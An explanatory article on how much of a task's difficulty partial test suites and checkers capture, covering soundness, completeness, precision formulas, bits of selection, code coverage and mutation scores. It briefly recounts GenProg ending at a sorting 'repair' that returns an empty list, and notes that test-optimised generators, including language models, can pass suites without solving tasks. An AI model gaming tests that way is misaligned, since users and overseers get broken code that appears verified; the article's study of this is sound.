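# How much of a task's difficulty a partial test suite or incomplete checker captures

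## What are sound, complete and partial checkers?

A checker is a procedure that accepts or rejects a proposed solution to a task. A teacher's answer key is one, and so is software that checks a mathematical proof line by line. In programming, the usual checker is a test suite, which is a collection of trial runs, each with an input and some way to judge the output. Most checkers test only part of what the task requires. A program can pass every test in its suite and still be wrong, because no test triggers the fault.

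Incomplete tests are an old problem in programming, but they matter more when a machine produces the solutions and the checker determines which to keep. In automated program repair, software tries to fix the bugs in other software. *Semantic Evolution over Populations for LLM-Guided Automated Program Repair* (2026) defines the goal as a program that passes every test in the suite, and scores each candidate by the fraction of tests it passes. If the suite covers half of what the users need, that score doesn't reward a candidate for getting the other half right. How much of a task's difficulty the suite captures is therefore a practical question, and stating it precisely requires a few definitions.

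### Where the right answers come from

A task is a demand that a solution can meet or fail to meet, and its specification states that demand. People often leave parts of the specification unwritten. *Specifications for a Sorting Program*, a UT Austin teaching page, lists several benefits of a formal specification, the first being that its author has to become clear about what the program should do. The generator is whatever proposes solutions, which may be a person, a search program or a language model.

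Writing a test means deciding which inputs to feed the program and how to judge the result (*Using Machine Learning to Generate Test Oracles*, 2021). The testing literature calls whatever judges the result an oracle, and the difficulty of getting one the oracle problem. The standard survey, *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015), collects 694 publications from 1978 to 2012 and groups them by the source of the verdict. The largest group, 317 papers, uses a formal specification. Another 245 derive the verdict from something else that is available, such as an earlier version of the program or a second program written by an independent team. A further 76 rely on failures that are obvious without any specification, such as a crash. The remaining 56 cover cases where no automatic oracle exists and a person has to judge the output.

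For some programs, even a person can't tell whether the output is correct. Barr and colleagues cite an old description of programs that people write to find an answer they don't already know, so nobody has a correct answer to compare the output with. Human judgement can also be wrong. Kaner, in *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing*, calls oracles heuristic devices that sometimes point to the wrong decision. The survey by Barr and colleagues allows that, philosophically, one could treat human judgement as correct by definition, but Kaner's view seems closer to practice, because someone who skims a column of a thousand numbers can easily miss the one that is wrong.

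### Two kinds of error

A false accept is a wrong solution that the checker passes. A false reject is a correct solution that the checker fails. A checker with no false accepts is sound, and a checker with no false rejects is complete. Barr and colleagues put this in symbols, with *D* for the oracle's verdict and *G* for the "ground truth", an imaginary oracle that always gives the right answer:

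- sound: *D(a)* ⇒ *G(a)*
- complete: *G(a)* ⇒ *D(a)*

Here *a* is a record of what the tester did to the program and how the program responded. An oracle is sound if everything it accepts is right, and complete if it accepts everything that is right. Nobody has access to *G* except in trivial cases, and the survey adds that oracles cannot in general be both sound and complete.

Either property is easy to achieve on its own. Meyer points out in *Soundness and completeness* that a checker that rejects everything is perfectly sound and one that accepts everything is perfectly complete. Real checkers fall between these useless extremes, and which error matters more depends on who has to deal with the result. Meyer writes about static analysers, which read a program's text and warn of possible faults without running it. A missed fault is in principle worse than a false alarm, but programmers stop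 using a tool that raises too many false alarms, so its makers have to keep them very rare.

False accepts become the worse error when the generator is a language model that can try again. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling through Resampling*, study models that produce solutions until one passes. A false reject then leads to one more attempt, while a false accept ends the search at a wrong answer with no sign of the error. A checker could in theory reject every correct solution, but they say it is unclear whether this ever happens. They give proof checkers as an example of checkers without false accepts, and unit tests, which test small pieces of a program, as an example of checkers with them.

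A partial checker tests only some of what the task requires, so some wrong solutions pass. By the definitions above, such a checker is unsound, although people call it incomplete in everyday speech. It may well be complete, since a suite that leaves half the task untested can still pass every correct program.

### Four checkers for a sorting task

Suppose the task is to write a program that sorts a list of numbers from smallest to largest. Given 3, 1, 2, it should return 1, 2, 3.

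The simplest checker for a sorting program runs it on many inputs and checks whether each output is in order. Every correct program passes, so the checker is complete. It is also badly unsound, since a program that always returns an empty list passes because an empty list has no two elements out of order. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) describe a real case in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*. MIT Lincoln Labs evaluated GenProg, a repair program that breeds variants of faulty code and favours those that pass more tests, on a faulty sorting program. The tests measured whether the output was in order, and GenProg's search ended at a program that always returned an empty list. Lehman and colleagues remark that people write test cases with human coders in mind, and presumably no human coder would have submitted that repair.

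The tests in this episode ran as written, but none covered the missing numbers. A wrong solution can also pass by interfering with the checker itself, but protecting the checker is a separate problem from faults that no test covers.

Another possible checker ignores order and tests whether the output has the same elements as the input, each the same number of times. Again, every correct program passes. A program that always returns an empty list now fails on any non-empty input, but one that returns its input unchanged passes. Testing on more inputs doesn't help with either checker. The program that always returns an empty list, for example, passes the order check on every input.

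The obvious remedy is to require both properties. UC Davis' *Lecture 11*, notes from a computer science course, makes the same point and shows how to compare the elements without sorting. From the input numbers *a₁ … a_N*, form the polynomial *P(x) = (x − a₁)(x − a₂)…(x − a_N)*, and form *Q(x)* in the same way from the output numbers. If the two lists hold the same numbers, the polynomials are identical. If they differ, *P* and *Q* can agree at no more than *N* − 1 values of *x*. So the checker picks *x* at random from a large set and tests whether *P(x)* equals *Q(x)*. With a thousand numbers and a billion values to pick from, a wrong output passes less than one time in a million, and a right output always passes. Barr and colleagues define soundness and completeness more loosely for probabilistic oracles like this one. The verdicts need only be correct more than half the time by a worthwhile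 margin, because repetition can then make the error as small as needed.

With an exact comparison in place of the random one, the combined checker accepts only the one right output for each input, so it is both sound and complete for the function "sort these numbers". This is consistent with the rule that oracles cannot in general be both, because the rule allows for easy cases and the verdict here concerns a single output. Deavours, who built a checker for sorting, likewise says that a program checker verifies that the output is correct for a certain input. If the check runs every time the program runs, it stops every wrong output, but if it runs only on fifty short lists, a program that goes wrong only on lists of more than a thousand numbers will pass.

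The combined checker also ignores running time. Suppose a program tries every possible ordering of a list until it finds one that is sorted. Twenty different numbers have about 2.4 quintillion orderings, so at a billion orderings a second the program could take 77 years. Its answer would be right, and whether accepting the program counts as a false accept depends on the specification. Henglein (2008), in *What is a sorting function*, defines sorting by input and output alone, so the slow program is correct by that definition. If the specification also requires an answer today, the same checker is unsound. Henglein also covers stable sorting, in which tied items keep their original order. The combined checker doesn't test for this, so it would accept a staff list sorted by surname in which two Smiths have swapped places. A checker is sound only relative to a specification, and even a perfect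 check of that specification doesn't cover requirements the specification leaves out.

The last checker most resembles an ordinary test suite. It has ten fixed inputs, each paired with its correct output, and accepts only that output. But a lookup table that holds the ten answers and returns nothing for any other input also passes. A more realistic faulty program drops repeated numbers, and it passes if none of the ten lists contains a repeat. For plain numbers, the checker makes no false rejects as long as the expected outputs are correct. With the staff list it might, because a task that doesn't require stability can have several correct answers and each example records only one.

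The order check is partial because its oracle is weak, and adding inputs would not fix that. The ten examples have a strict oracle but are partial because they cover too few inputs, so adding examples would bring them closer to a complete checker.

### The same words the other way round

Some of the literature swaps the meanings of "sound" and "complete". Meyer explains why. Suppose a tool looks for dead code, meaning parts of a program that can never run, and wrongly marks a live part as dead. If the tool warns programmers about bad style, it has raised a false alarm and is incomplete. If it belongs to a compiler that deletes dead code, the same mistake removes something the program needs, and the tool is unsound. The words swap because people regard a different outcome as the good one in each case.

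Meyer uses the terms for static analysis as defined above, so a sound analysis reports all errors and a complete one reports only errors. The Software Engineering Institute (SEI) at Carnegie Mellon University reverses the terms in its guidance on choosing analysis tools, where a complete tool finds all violations and a sound one raises no false alarms. Electronic Design's *What's the Difference Between Sound and Unsound Static Analysis?* agrees with Meyer and warns that some people use "sound" for tools that merely raise no false alarms.

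The formal theory of testing defines these terms in a third way. *Testing Concurrent Systems* (Tretmans, 1999) calls a test suite sound if every correct implementation passes it, even if some incorrect ones pass too. This makes sense if a failed test is read as a claim that the program is faulty, because with a sound suite that claim is always true. A suite is "exhaustive" if every incorrect implementation fails it, and "complete" if it is both sound and exhaustive. *Generating Complete and Finite Test Suite for ioco* (Simao and Petrenko, 2014) uses the terms in the same way.

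| Usage | No wrong solution passes | No correct solution fails |
|---|---|---|
| Barr and colleagues, Meyer, Electronic Design | sound | complete |
| SEI | complete | sound |
| Tretmans, Simao and Petrenko | exhaustive | sound |

"False positive" is also ambiguous. Stroebl and colleagues use it for a wrong solution that passes. In *OASIs*, Jahangirova, Clark and colleagues present a tool that plants faults in a program to find the ones an oracle misses, and they call each miss a "false negative". "False accept" and "false reject" are less ambiguous.

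### Why the set of possible faults matters

Tretmans notes that test suites that are complete in his sense are usually infinite, so nobody can run them. In the sorting task, for example, there are infinitely many lists, and a lookup table can pass any finite set of examples. A checker that reads the program's text cannot settle every case either. Rice's theorem, which Meyer cites, rules out a checker that is both sound and complete for all programs on any sufficiently interesting question about what they do. The theorem still allows a proof that a particular program sorts correctly.

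A finite suite can be enough if the tester restricts the set of possible implementations in advance. Simao and Petrenko do this for models of devices that exchange inputs and outputs, and they call the set a "fault domain". They show how to construct a finite suite that passes every correct implementation in the set and catches every faulty one. The guarantee holds only within that set and under some further assumptions, including that a device that could either take an input or produce an output always takes the input first.

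Suppose the task is to sort a list, and the only programs anyone might submit are a correct one, one that returns an empty list and one that returns its input unchanged. A single test, with input 2, 1 and expected output 1, 2, is enough to separate the correct program from the other two. If someone can also submit a lookup table containing only that entry, the same test is unsound because it accepts an incorrect program. How much of the task a suite captures therefore depends partly on which mistakes the generator tends to make and how often, so counting the tests is not enough to measure it.

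## How can the captured share of difficulty be measured?

A useful measure has to compare how hard it is to pass the checker with how hard it is to solve the task. There are three fairly natural ways to do this. The first is to compare the least effort needed to produce a passing solution with the least effort needed to produce a correct one. The second is to calculate precision, the share of accepted solutions that are correct. The third is to run the same solutions on held-out tests, which are never shown to the generator, and measure how far the pass rate drops.

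### What each measure misses

The measured share depends on the unit of effort and on the tools the generator starts with. In the earlier sorting task, the checker only tests whether the output is in order, so the shortest program that passes is one line that returns an empty list. A correct sort written from scratch takes perhaps ten lines, so in lines of code the check captures about a tenth of the difficulty. With Python's built-in sort, the correct program is also one line long, and the same check seems to capture all of the difficulty.

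Comparing the easiest solutions also assumes that the generator will find the trick, as GenProg did and a human programmer might not. A known trick puts an upper limit on the difficulty of passing, but it is rarely possible to rule out an easier one.

Measuring precision doesn't require searching for ways to trick the checker. It only requires sampling solutions from the generator, keeping those that pass, and calculating what share of them are correct. But a good generator makes any checker look good. *Test-Time Self-Play* (2026) compares checkers of different strengths, the weakest of which accepts every candidate program. If 95% of a generator's programs are correct, that checker has 95% precision even though it filters out nothing.

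The held-out drop can reveal faults that the visible tests miss. HumanEval is a set of short Python tasks with a few tests each, and one task is to sort number words such as "three one five". Stroebl and colleagues show a program that Code Llama 7B, a small language model, wrote for this task. The program goes through the words from "zero" to "nine" and outputs each one that occurs in the input, so "one one" becomes "one". It passes the original tests but fails the extended set, HumanEval+.

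A fault that neither set of tests covers causes no drop. Stroebl and colleagues assume that a solution is correct if it passes the extended tests, and they note that the gaps they report would only grow if this were false. Faulty held-out tests can instead make the drop too large by failing correct solutions. In MBPP+, the extended version of another set of Python tasks, Stroebl and colleagues found 28 tasks where every solution that passed the original tests failed the extended ones. They removed those tasks, since the main cause was a bug in how the extended tests compared large numbers. The drop also vanishes if the same tests both select and judge the solutions. In *Test-Time Self-Play*, the strongest checker combines the public and private tests, which together also decide which programs count as correct, so the checker's precision is 100% by definition.

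### The precision formula

Let *p* be the chance that a sample from the generator is correct, *t* the chance that the checker accepts a correct sample, and *f* (the false accept rate) the chance that it accepts a wrong one. Suppose *p* is 1%, *t* is 1 and *f* is 5%, and the generator writes 10,000 programs for one task. The checker accepts all 100 correct programs and 495 of the 9,900 wrong ones. So 100 of the 595 accepted programs are correct, a precision of 16.8%.

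In general, a sample is both correct and accepted with probability *tp*, and both wrong and accepted with probability *f*(1 − *p*). Precision is the first of these divided by their sum:

*precision = tp / (tp + f(1 − p))*

*ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) derives this formula from Bayes' rule. It is easier to remember as odds. Before the check, the odds that a sample is correct are *p* to 1 − *p*, and passing the check multiplies them by *t/f*. In the example, *t/f* is 20, so odds of 1 to 99 become 20 to 99.

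If the task becomes a hundred times harder for the same generator, so that *p* is 0.01%, and the checker's error rates stay the same, then of 10,000 programs, one is correct and about 500 wrong ones pass. Precision falls to 0.2%. Drawing more samples makes it more likely that something passes, but *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) shows that the chance of ending up with a correct solution levels off at the precision.

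If the held-out tests are perfect, the pass rate on the easier task falls from 5.95% on the visible tests to 1% on the held-out tests, and on the harder task it falls from 5.01% to 0.01%. Both drops are about 5 percentage points, so the size of the drop barely distinguishes the two tasks. Dividing the held-out pass rate by the visible one, instead of subtracting, gives the precision again.

The ratio of the effort needed to pass to the effort needed to be correct also gives the precision if the generator is a blind sampler, meaning one that draws independent samples and learns nothing from failures. Dorner and colleagues give the expected number of tries to pass as 1 / (*tp* + *f*(1 − *p*)), which would be 1/*p* with a perfect checker. On the easier task, it takes 16.8 tries to pass and 100 to be correct, so the ratio is 16.8%, the same as the precision. The ratio equals the precision exactly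 whenever *t* = 1. On the harder task, passing takes about 20 tries and a correct solution takes 10,000.

### Counting in bits

Each bit of selection halves the set of candidates, so if one sample in 100 is correct, finding a correct one takes log₂(100), or about 6.6 bits. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) explains why a logarithm is the right function. It describes a searcher who draws random points until one hits a target, and sets three requirements for any measure of the search's difficulty. The measure must depend continuously on the probability of a hit and on nothing else, it must be higher for rarer targets, and when the search narrows through nested sets, the difficulties of the steps must add up to the total. Only a logarithm meets all three requirements, so difficulty is proportional to the log of the expected number of draws.

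With a complete checker the sets are nested in this way, because every correct solution lies among the accepted ones and every accepted one among all samples. The difficulty of the task then splits into a part that the checker supplies and a part that it leaves over:

*log₂(1/p) = log₂(precision/p) + log₂(1/precision)*

On the easier task above, the 6.64 bits split into 4.07 supplied and 2.57 left over.

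The term log₂(precision/*p*) has the same form as "active information", which Díaz-Pachón and Hössjer (2022) define in *Assessing, testing and estimating the amount of fine-tuning* as the log of the ratio between an informed search's chance of hitting its target and a baseline search's chance. Their baseline is usually a uniform search, whereas here it is the generator's output without a checker. *The Famine of Forte* (2016) gives a geometric reading, in which the improved search is equivalent to uniform random sampling from a smaller space. Applying the measure to a test suite extends this work, and the bit counts that follow are calculated here rather than taken from published results.

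With *t* = 1 and *f* = 5%, the numbers are:

| Chance that a sample is correct | Precision | Bits needed | Bits the checker supplies | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95.2% | 1.0 | 0.9 | 93% |
| 10% | 69.0% | 3.3 | 2.8 | 84% |
| 1% | 16.8% | 6.6 | 4.1 | 61% |
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 13.3 | 4.3 | 33% |
| 0.0001% | 0.002% | 19.9 | 4.3 | 22% |

However hard the task, the checker can supply at most log₂(*t/f*) bits, which is 4.32 here. By the precision formula, precision/*p* equals *t* / (*tp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). As long as the checker accepts correct solutions at least as often as wrong ones, the denominator is at least *f*, so the ratio is at most *t/f*. The number of bits needed has no upper limit, so the same checker captures a smaller share of a harder task.

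False rejects also lower the ceiling. If the checker rejects half of the correct solutions, *t/f* halves and the ceiling drops by one bit. *Test-Time Self-Play* includes artificial checkers that reject roughly 25%, 50% and 75% of the wrong programs in a calibration sample. If these checkers accept every correct program, their ceilings are about 0.4, 1 and 2 bits.

Rates from a real model show the same pattern. For Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval+, Stroebl and colleagues report a *t* of 1 and an *f* of 25%, with a *p* of 87% on easy tasks and 13% on hard ones. The easy tasks need 0.20 bits, and the original tests supply 0.15, about three quarters. The hard tasks need 2.9 bits, and the tests supply 1.5, about half. This calculation uses the same *f* for both groups, as their model does, although the true rate may differ between them.

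The share depends heavily on whether difficulty is measured in tries or bits. At *p* = 1%, passing the checker takes 17% as many tries as finding a correct solution, but 61% as many bits. Someone who pays for every sample will care more about tries. Bits are convenient because the part the checker supplies and the part left over add up to the whole, but 61% seems high for a checker whose accepted solutions are mostly wrong. On either scale, the share falls as the task gets harder.

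Youden's index, *t* − *f*, is a simpler measure that leaves out *p*. Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025) use it to describe a checker's quality in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*. For hard tasks, the index obscures most of the important differences between checkers. With *t* = 1, cutting *f* from 5% to 0.5% raises the index only from 0.95 to 0.995, but it raises the ceiling from 4.3 to 7.6 bits and, at *p* = 0.01%, precision from 0.2% to 2%. The paper's formula for a sampler that keeps the first accepted answer includes both the index and the overall acceptance rate, so the index alone doesn't determine the result.

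Some checkers return a score and let the user choose the threshold for acceptance, unlike a suite that only passes or fails each program. A stricter threshold lowers both *t* and *f*, and the ceiling rises if *f* falls faster. Dorner and colleagues prove that as the threshold gets stricter, precision approaches a limit that depends on *p* and on the ratio of *t* to *f* as both approach zero. If some threshold admits a few correct answers and no wrong ones, precision reaches 100%. Dorner and colleagues also show that results at lenient thresholds don't generally predict results at strict ones, so two checkers that look equally good at first can later differ widely.

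### Why properties do not add up

Counting how many of a task's required properties a suite tests can overstate how much of the difficulty it captures. Sorting, for example, requires the output to be in order and to contain the right elements. A checker that tests only one of these properties captures half of the task by this count, but either property alone is trivial to satisfy, and nearly all of the difficulty lies in satisfying both at once.

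Suppose a generator returns an empty list in 49.5% of its programs, returns the input unchanged in another 49.5%, and sorts correctly in the remaining 1%. On a suite with enough unsorted lists, 50.5% of its programs pass the order check, so passing takes 0.99 bits. Passing the elements check also takes 0.99 bits. The two figures add up to about 2 bits, but solving the task takes 6.6.

The difficulties of the two checks add up if the second check applies only to programs that have passed the first. Among programs that pass the order check, 2% also keep the elements, which adds 5.7 bits and brings the total to 6.6. Swapping the checks gives the same two numbers, but the elements check is now worth 0.99 bits and the order check 5.7. So neither property has a fixed share of the difficulty. For this generator, a suite that tests either property alone captures 15% of the bits, and adding the other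 captures the rest.

The two checks work so well together because no wrong program passes both. Each has an *f* of 50%, so if their errors were independent, a quarter of the wrong programs would pass both.

Several checks together can also capture less than expected. Iyengar studied eight language models as judges of answers to MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. A single call to a randomly chosen judge accepts 93.1% of the correct answers and 50.7% of the wrong ones, while a majority vote over nine such calls accepts 95.5% and 53.4%. The ceiling falls from 0.88 bits to 0.84, so the eight extra calls add nothing. These rates pool many problems, but Iyengar also calculated the best attainable precision for each problem, and on average it hardly changed. This is probably because a third of the wrong answers pass at least six of the eight judges, so further calls mostly repeat the same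 mistake.

### The same suite with another generator

All of these numbers depend on both the checker and the generator. *p* depends on how good the generator is, and *f* depends on which mistakes it makes, because *f* is a share of that generator's wrong solutions. For example, on a suite of unsorted lists, the order check has an *f* of 0% if the generator's only mistake is to return the input unchanged, and 100% if its only mistake is to return an empty list.

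*f* varies widely among real models. Iyengar measured it for the original HumanEval tests with 17 language models, using HumanEval+ to decide which solutions were correct. It ranged from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a small and weak model, to 31% for GPT-4o, and rose with the models' accuracy (rank correlation 0.97). With *t* = 1, the same tests have a ceiling of 6.1 bits for Vicuna-7B and 1.7 bits for GPT-4o.

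This seems to contradict Stroebl and colleagues, who found that weaker models produce more false positives. But they measured the share of accepted solutions that are wrong, while *f* is the share of wrong solutions that are accepted. The formula allows both results. Suppose a weak model solves the task in 10% of attempts with an *f* of 1.5%, and a strong one solves it in 90% with an *f* of 31%. Precision is 88% for the weak model and 97% for the strong one, even though the strong model's mistakes pass about twenty times as often. A strong model's passing solutions are more trustworthy mainly because it makes fewer mistakes. The share of bits, however, is 95% for the weak model and only 68% for the strong one.

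Iyengar concludes that the error rates need to be remeasured whenever the generator changes. The usual method is to run a pilot, which means drawing some samples for each task, labeling them as correct or wrong by a better standard than the checker, and counting the checker's errors. Averaging the rates over tasks can mislead, because the formula applies to one task at a time and a checker's leniency may vary with how well the generator does on a task. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, Iyengar used averaged rates to predict the benefit of nine judge calls over one when choosing among 64 candidates. The predicted gain was 10.0 percentage points, and the actual gain was 4.8.

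For very hard tasks, *p* may be impractical to estimate, since at 0.01% a correct solution appears on average once in 10,000 samples. Wrong solutions are plentiful, so *f* is easier to estimate, and for a complete checker it gives the ceiling without *p*. But showing that *f* is very small also takes many samples. If none of 300 wrong solutions passes, *f* could still be about 1% at 95% confidence, which supports a ceiling of only 6.6 bits. Supporting 13.3 bits would take about 30,000 wrong solutions from the same generator with no false accepts, all confirmed wrong by a more reliable standard.

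## What do code coverage and mutation scores tell us?

To measure *f*, a tester needs wrong solutions from the generator in question and a better standard to label them with. A tester can calculate code coverage and mutation scores without either, from a correct program and its test suite. Code coverage is the share of a program's lines, branches or conditions that the tests execute. A mutation score is the share of planted faults that the tests detect.

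### Three kinds of coverage

Suppose a shop charges 5 euros for delivery, but delivers free to members and on orders of at least 50 euros:

```
def delivery(total, member):
    cost = 5
    if total >= 50 or member:
        cost = 0
    return cost
```

One test, a 60-euro order from a non-member, runs every statement in this function, so statement coverage is 100%. But that test doesn't cover an order for which the customer has to pay. Full branch coverage, also called decision coverage, requires both outcomes of the `if`, so it needs another test, such as a 20-euro order from a non-member.

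Condition coverage is based on the individual conditions within a decision, which here are order size and membership. *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (Inozemtseva and Holmes, 2014) uses a strict form called modified condition coverage, which requires four tests for a decision with two conditions. Here the tests would be a large and a small order from a member, and a large and a small order from a non-member. A US Federal Aviation Administration standard requires a very similar criterion for the most critical aircraft software.

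Now suppose the suite places all four orders without checking the results. Its coverage is 100% on all three measures, but it fails only programs that crash. A program that charges everyone 1,000 euros for delivery would pass. If none of a generator's wrong programs crash, *f* is 100%, and the suite can supply at most log₂(*t/f*) = 0 bits.

The suite lacks assertions, the lines in a test that state what the result should be. According to *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020), Zhang and Mesbah found that both the number of assertions and assertion coverage correlate strongly with how effective a Java test suite is.

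Coverage also depends on which program the tests run. A program that returns an empty list instead of sorting has one line, so a single test covers all of it.

### How mutation testing works

Mutation testing starts with a program that passes its test suite. A tool makes many copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small fault. In *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014) used a common set of changes: replacing a constant or an operator, modifying a branch condition, or deleting a statement. The tool then runs the suite on every mutant, and the suite detects a mutant if any test fails. The mutation score is the number of mutants detected divided by the total.

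Take the four delivery tests again, this time with the correct cost asserted in each, and four mutants:

| Change to the program | A test that detects it |
|---|---|
| `or` becomes `and` | 60 euros, non-member |
| `cost = 0` disappears | 60 euros, non-member |
| `cost = 5` becomes `cost = 0` | 20 euros, non-member |
| `>=` becomes `>` | none |

The mutation score is 75%. The surviving mutant charges for delivery on an order of exactly 50 euros. Adding a fifth test, with a 50-euro order from a non-member, detects this mutant and raises the score to 100%. Without their assertions, the five tests would detect none of the mutants, so the mutation score reveals a weakness that coverage does not.

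Some mutants behave exactly like the original program. *Lecture 2*, a set of course notes, gives the example of a function that returns *a* if *a* < *b* and otherwise returns *b*. Changing < to ≤ affects which variable is returned only when the two are equal, so the output stays the same. No test can detect such an "equivalent" mutant, so it shouldn't count against the suite. But no program can identify all equivalent mutants, and finding them by hand is slow and error-prone.

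Inozemtseva and Holmes treated a mutant as equivalent if the developers' full suite missed it. This removed between 0.4% and 35% of the mutants, depending on the program, and they acknowledge that the method tends to remove too many. It also gives the full suite a perfect score by definition, so the scores can be used to rank smaller suites drawn from the full one, but not to measure what the full suite misses. Just and colleagues left the equivalent mutants in, which makes every score somewhat too low but matters little when comparing two suites on the same mutants.

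With equivalent mutants removed, a mutation score measures *f* for an artificial generator whose only wrong solutions are the mutants. For that generator, *f* would be one minus the score, so a score of 80% would mean an *f* of 20% and a ceiling of 2.3 bits. For any other generator, the accuracy of this estimate depends on how closely the generator's mistakes resemble the mutants.

### Two assumptions about mistakes

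The case for that resemblance rests on two assumptions from DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward (1978). The competent programmer hypothesis is that programmers write programs that are close to correct, so their errors are small. The coupling effect is that tests which catch simple faults also catch complex ones. Just and colleagues use a more precise version, in which a complex fault is coupled to a set of simple faults if any test that exposes all the simple faults also exposes the complex one.

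The competent programmer hypothesis looks doubtful for code written by a model optimised to pass tests. A human programmer usually tries to do what the task asks and makes a small mistake. Optimisation for passing tests rewards any program that passes, however far it is from a correct one. For example, a program that returns an empty list is not a small edit away from a correct sort, and neither is a lookup table.

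The coupling effect also fails for the lookup table. Even if a suite of ten fixed lists detects every mutant of a correct sorting program, a table that holds those ten answers still passes. This is an extreme case, and many of a model's mistakes are probably ordinary slips, such as `>` for `>=`, which mutants imitate well. The Code Llama program that turned "one one" into "one" is somewhere in between. It was a plausible attempt, but its method was wrong, and no change to a single operator would repair it.

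The studies that compare code coverage and mutation scores with real faults mostly use faults made by human programmers, so they test the assumptions under fairly favourable conditions.

### Coverage and the size of the suite

Inozemtseva and Holmes studied five Java programs of 80,000 to 724,000 lines. They drew random suites from each program's own tests, 1,000 suites of 3 tests, 1,000 of 10, 1,000 of 30 and so on, for a total of 31,000 across the five programs. They measured each suite's coverage and the share of mutants it detected, then compared the two with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if both rank the suites in the same order and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated.

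Without controlling for suite size, the correlation (τ) between coverage and mutants detected was between 0.79 and 0.95. But a suite with more tests tends to cover more code and detect more mutants, so size alone could produce much of this correlation. Among suites with the same number of tests, the correlation was always lower. For Apache POI, a library for Microsoft documents, it fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85, depending on the suite size and the kind of coverage. For Joda Time, a date and time library, it fell from about 0.8 to practically zero.

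Inozemtseva and Holmes also calculated effectiveness using only the mutants in code that the suite runs. For suites of a fixed size, this score generally had a low correlation with coverage. So coverage shows how much code the tests run, but gives little indication of how well they check it. Using stricter kinds of coverage didn't help, because the suites ranked in nearly the same order under all three kinds. They recommend using coverage to find under-tested parts of a program and advise against making it a target.

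Their study counts detected mutants, so it can't show directly how coverage relates to real faults. Kochhar and colleagues used the development history of two large systems instead. *On the Effectiveness of Snapshot Testing* (2026) reports that they found a moderate correlation between coverage and effectiveness in one system and a strong one in the other.

### Do suites that catch mutants catch real faults?

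Just and colleagues collected 357 faults that developers had found and fixed in five Java programs, and generated 230,000 mutants. When developers discover a fault, they usually add or strengthen a test that exposes it, which lets us compare the suite before and after that change. If real faults are coupled to mutants, the improved suite should also detect more mutants.

The mutation score rose in 75% of 480 such pairs of suites, while statement coverage rose in only 46%. Part of the rise in mutation score came from tests reaching new code. The mutation score still rose in 59% of the pairs where coverage stayed the same, but the new test detected only about two extra mutants on average. A change that small is easy to overlook in a score based on hundreds of mutants.

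73% of the faults were coupled to at least one mutant. Just and colleagues examined the other 95 by hand and judged that better mutation tools could imitate 32 of them. They found no suitable kind of mutant for the remaining 63, or 17% of all the faults. In 37 of these, the developers had to modify or rewrite the algorithm because it was wrong or too simple. Mutation scores may therefore be a poor guide for generators whose errors lie mainly in the choice of method.

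Another of the 63 faults was in a line that checked whether either of two numbers was zero by multiplying them and comparing the product with zero. This check can fail in 32-bit arithmetic, where 65,536 times 65,536 comes out as zero. A suite can detect every mutant of the corrected line without testing two numbers that large.

Just and colleagues also generated 35,141 suites automatically and checked which ones detected the real faults. The correlation between mutation score and detection was usually moderate or strong, and in four of the five programs it was significantly stronger than the correlation for statement coverage.

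But they didn't hold the number of tests constant. Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018) did, in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, using 231 of the same Java faults and 68 faults in C programs. They pooled developers' tests with generated ones and drew 10,000 random suites at each size. Most correlations between mutation score and fault detection were between 0.35 and 0.75 when suites of different sizes were mixed, but fell to roughly 0.05 to 0.20 when size was fixed.

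Suites with high mutation scores were still better at detecting some faults. Papadakis and colleagues compared the top 10% by mutation score with all the random suites of the same size. For 138 of the Java faults and 59 of the C faults, the top suites were significantly more likely to detect the fault, with average improvements of 11% and 46% respectively. They found no significant improvement for the other faults. One explanation is that very few mutants are relevant to any given fault. Half of the faults had at least one mutant that behaved very much like them, but such mutants made up less than 1% of the total, so the rest mostly add noise to the score.

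### A limit on the correlations

Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size*, argue that fixing the number of tests produces misleadingly low correlations. Part of their objection is that developers don't aim for a fixed number of tests and often strengthen an existing test instead of adding one, so the number of tests is a poor measure of how much work went into a suite.

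The other part is mathematical. A suite either detects a particular fault or it doesn't, and the correlation between a yes-or-no result and a continuous score can't reach 1. If a share *q* of the suites detect the fault and the scores follow a normal distribution, the highest possible correlation is

*r_max = exp(−z²/2) / √(2πq(1 − q))*

where *z* is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability *q*. The limit is about 0.8 when half of the suites detect the fault, and 0.58 when 10% or 90% do.

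Large random suites nearly always detect a fault that many tests expose. For one fault in the Closure compiler, 23 of the 6,068 tests in the pool that Papadakis and colleagues used detect it. A random tenth of the pool misses the fault with a probability of about 0.9²³, or 9%. For suites of that size, even a perfect relationship between score and detection would give a correlation of only 0.56. This limit is below 0.1 for 15% of the Java faults when suites are a tenth of the pool.

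This undermines the claim that the relationship is weak, but it doesn't show that the relationship is strong. The comparison of top-scoring suites with random ones seems more informative, because it measures detection directly and this limit doesn't apply to it. The limit also doesn't apply to Inozemtseva and Holmes's results, because they measured the share of mutants killed rather than a yes-or-no result. However, the practical objection to fixing the number of tests does apply to their results.

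### When a language model writes the tests

Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?*, repeated these comparisons with tests written by 11 language models. The models wrote about 101,000 tests for 318 Java methods (small units of a program), each of which had once contained a real fault. Two models ran both with and without step-by-step reasoning, making 13 settings to compare.

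When the models saw the corrected code, the settings with higher average branch coverage also detected more of the real faults, with a correlation of 0.86. The correlation was equally strong for the mutation score. Fixing the number of tests at five or ten hardly changed the correlation for branch coverage. Among suites from a single model, though, the correlations were weak for both measures. The scores could therefore help someone choose between models, although 13 data points are not many. They are little help in deciding which of one model's suites to trust.

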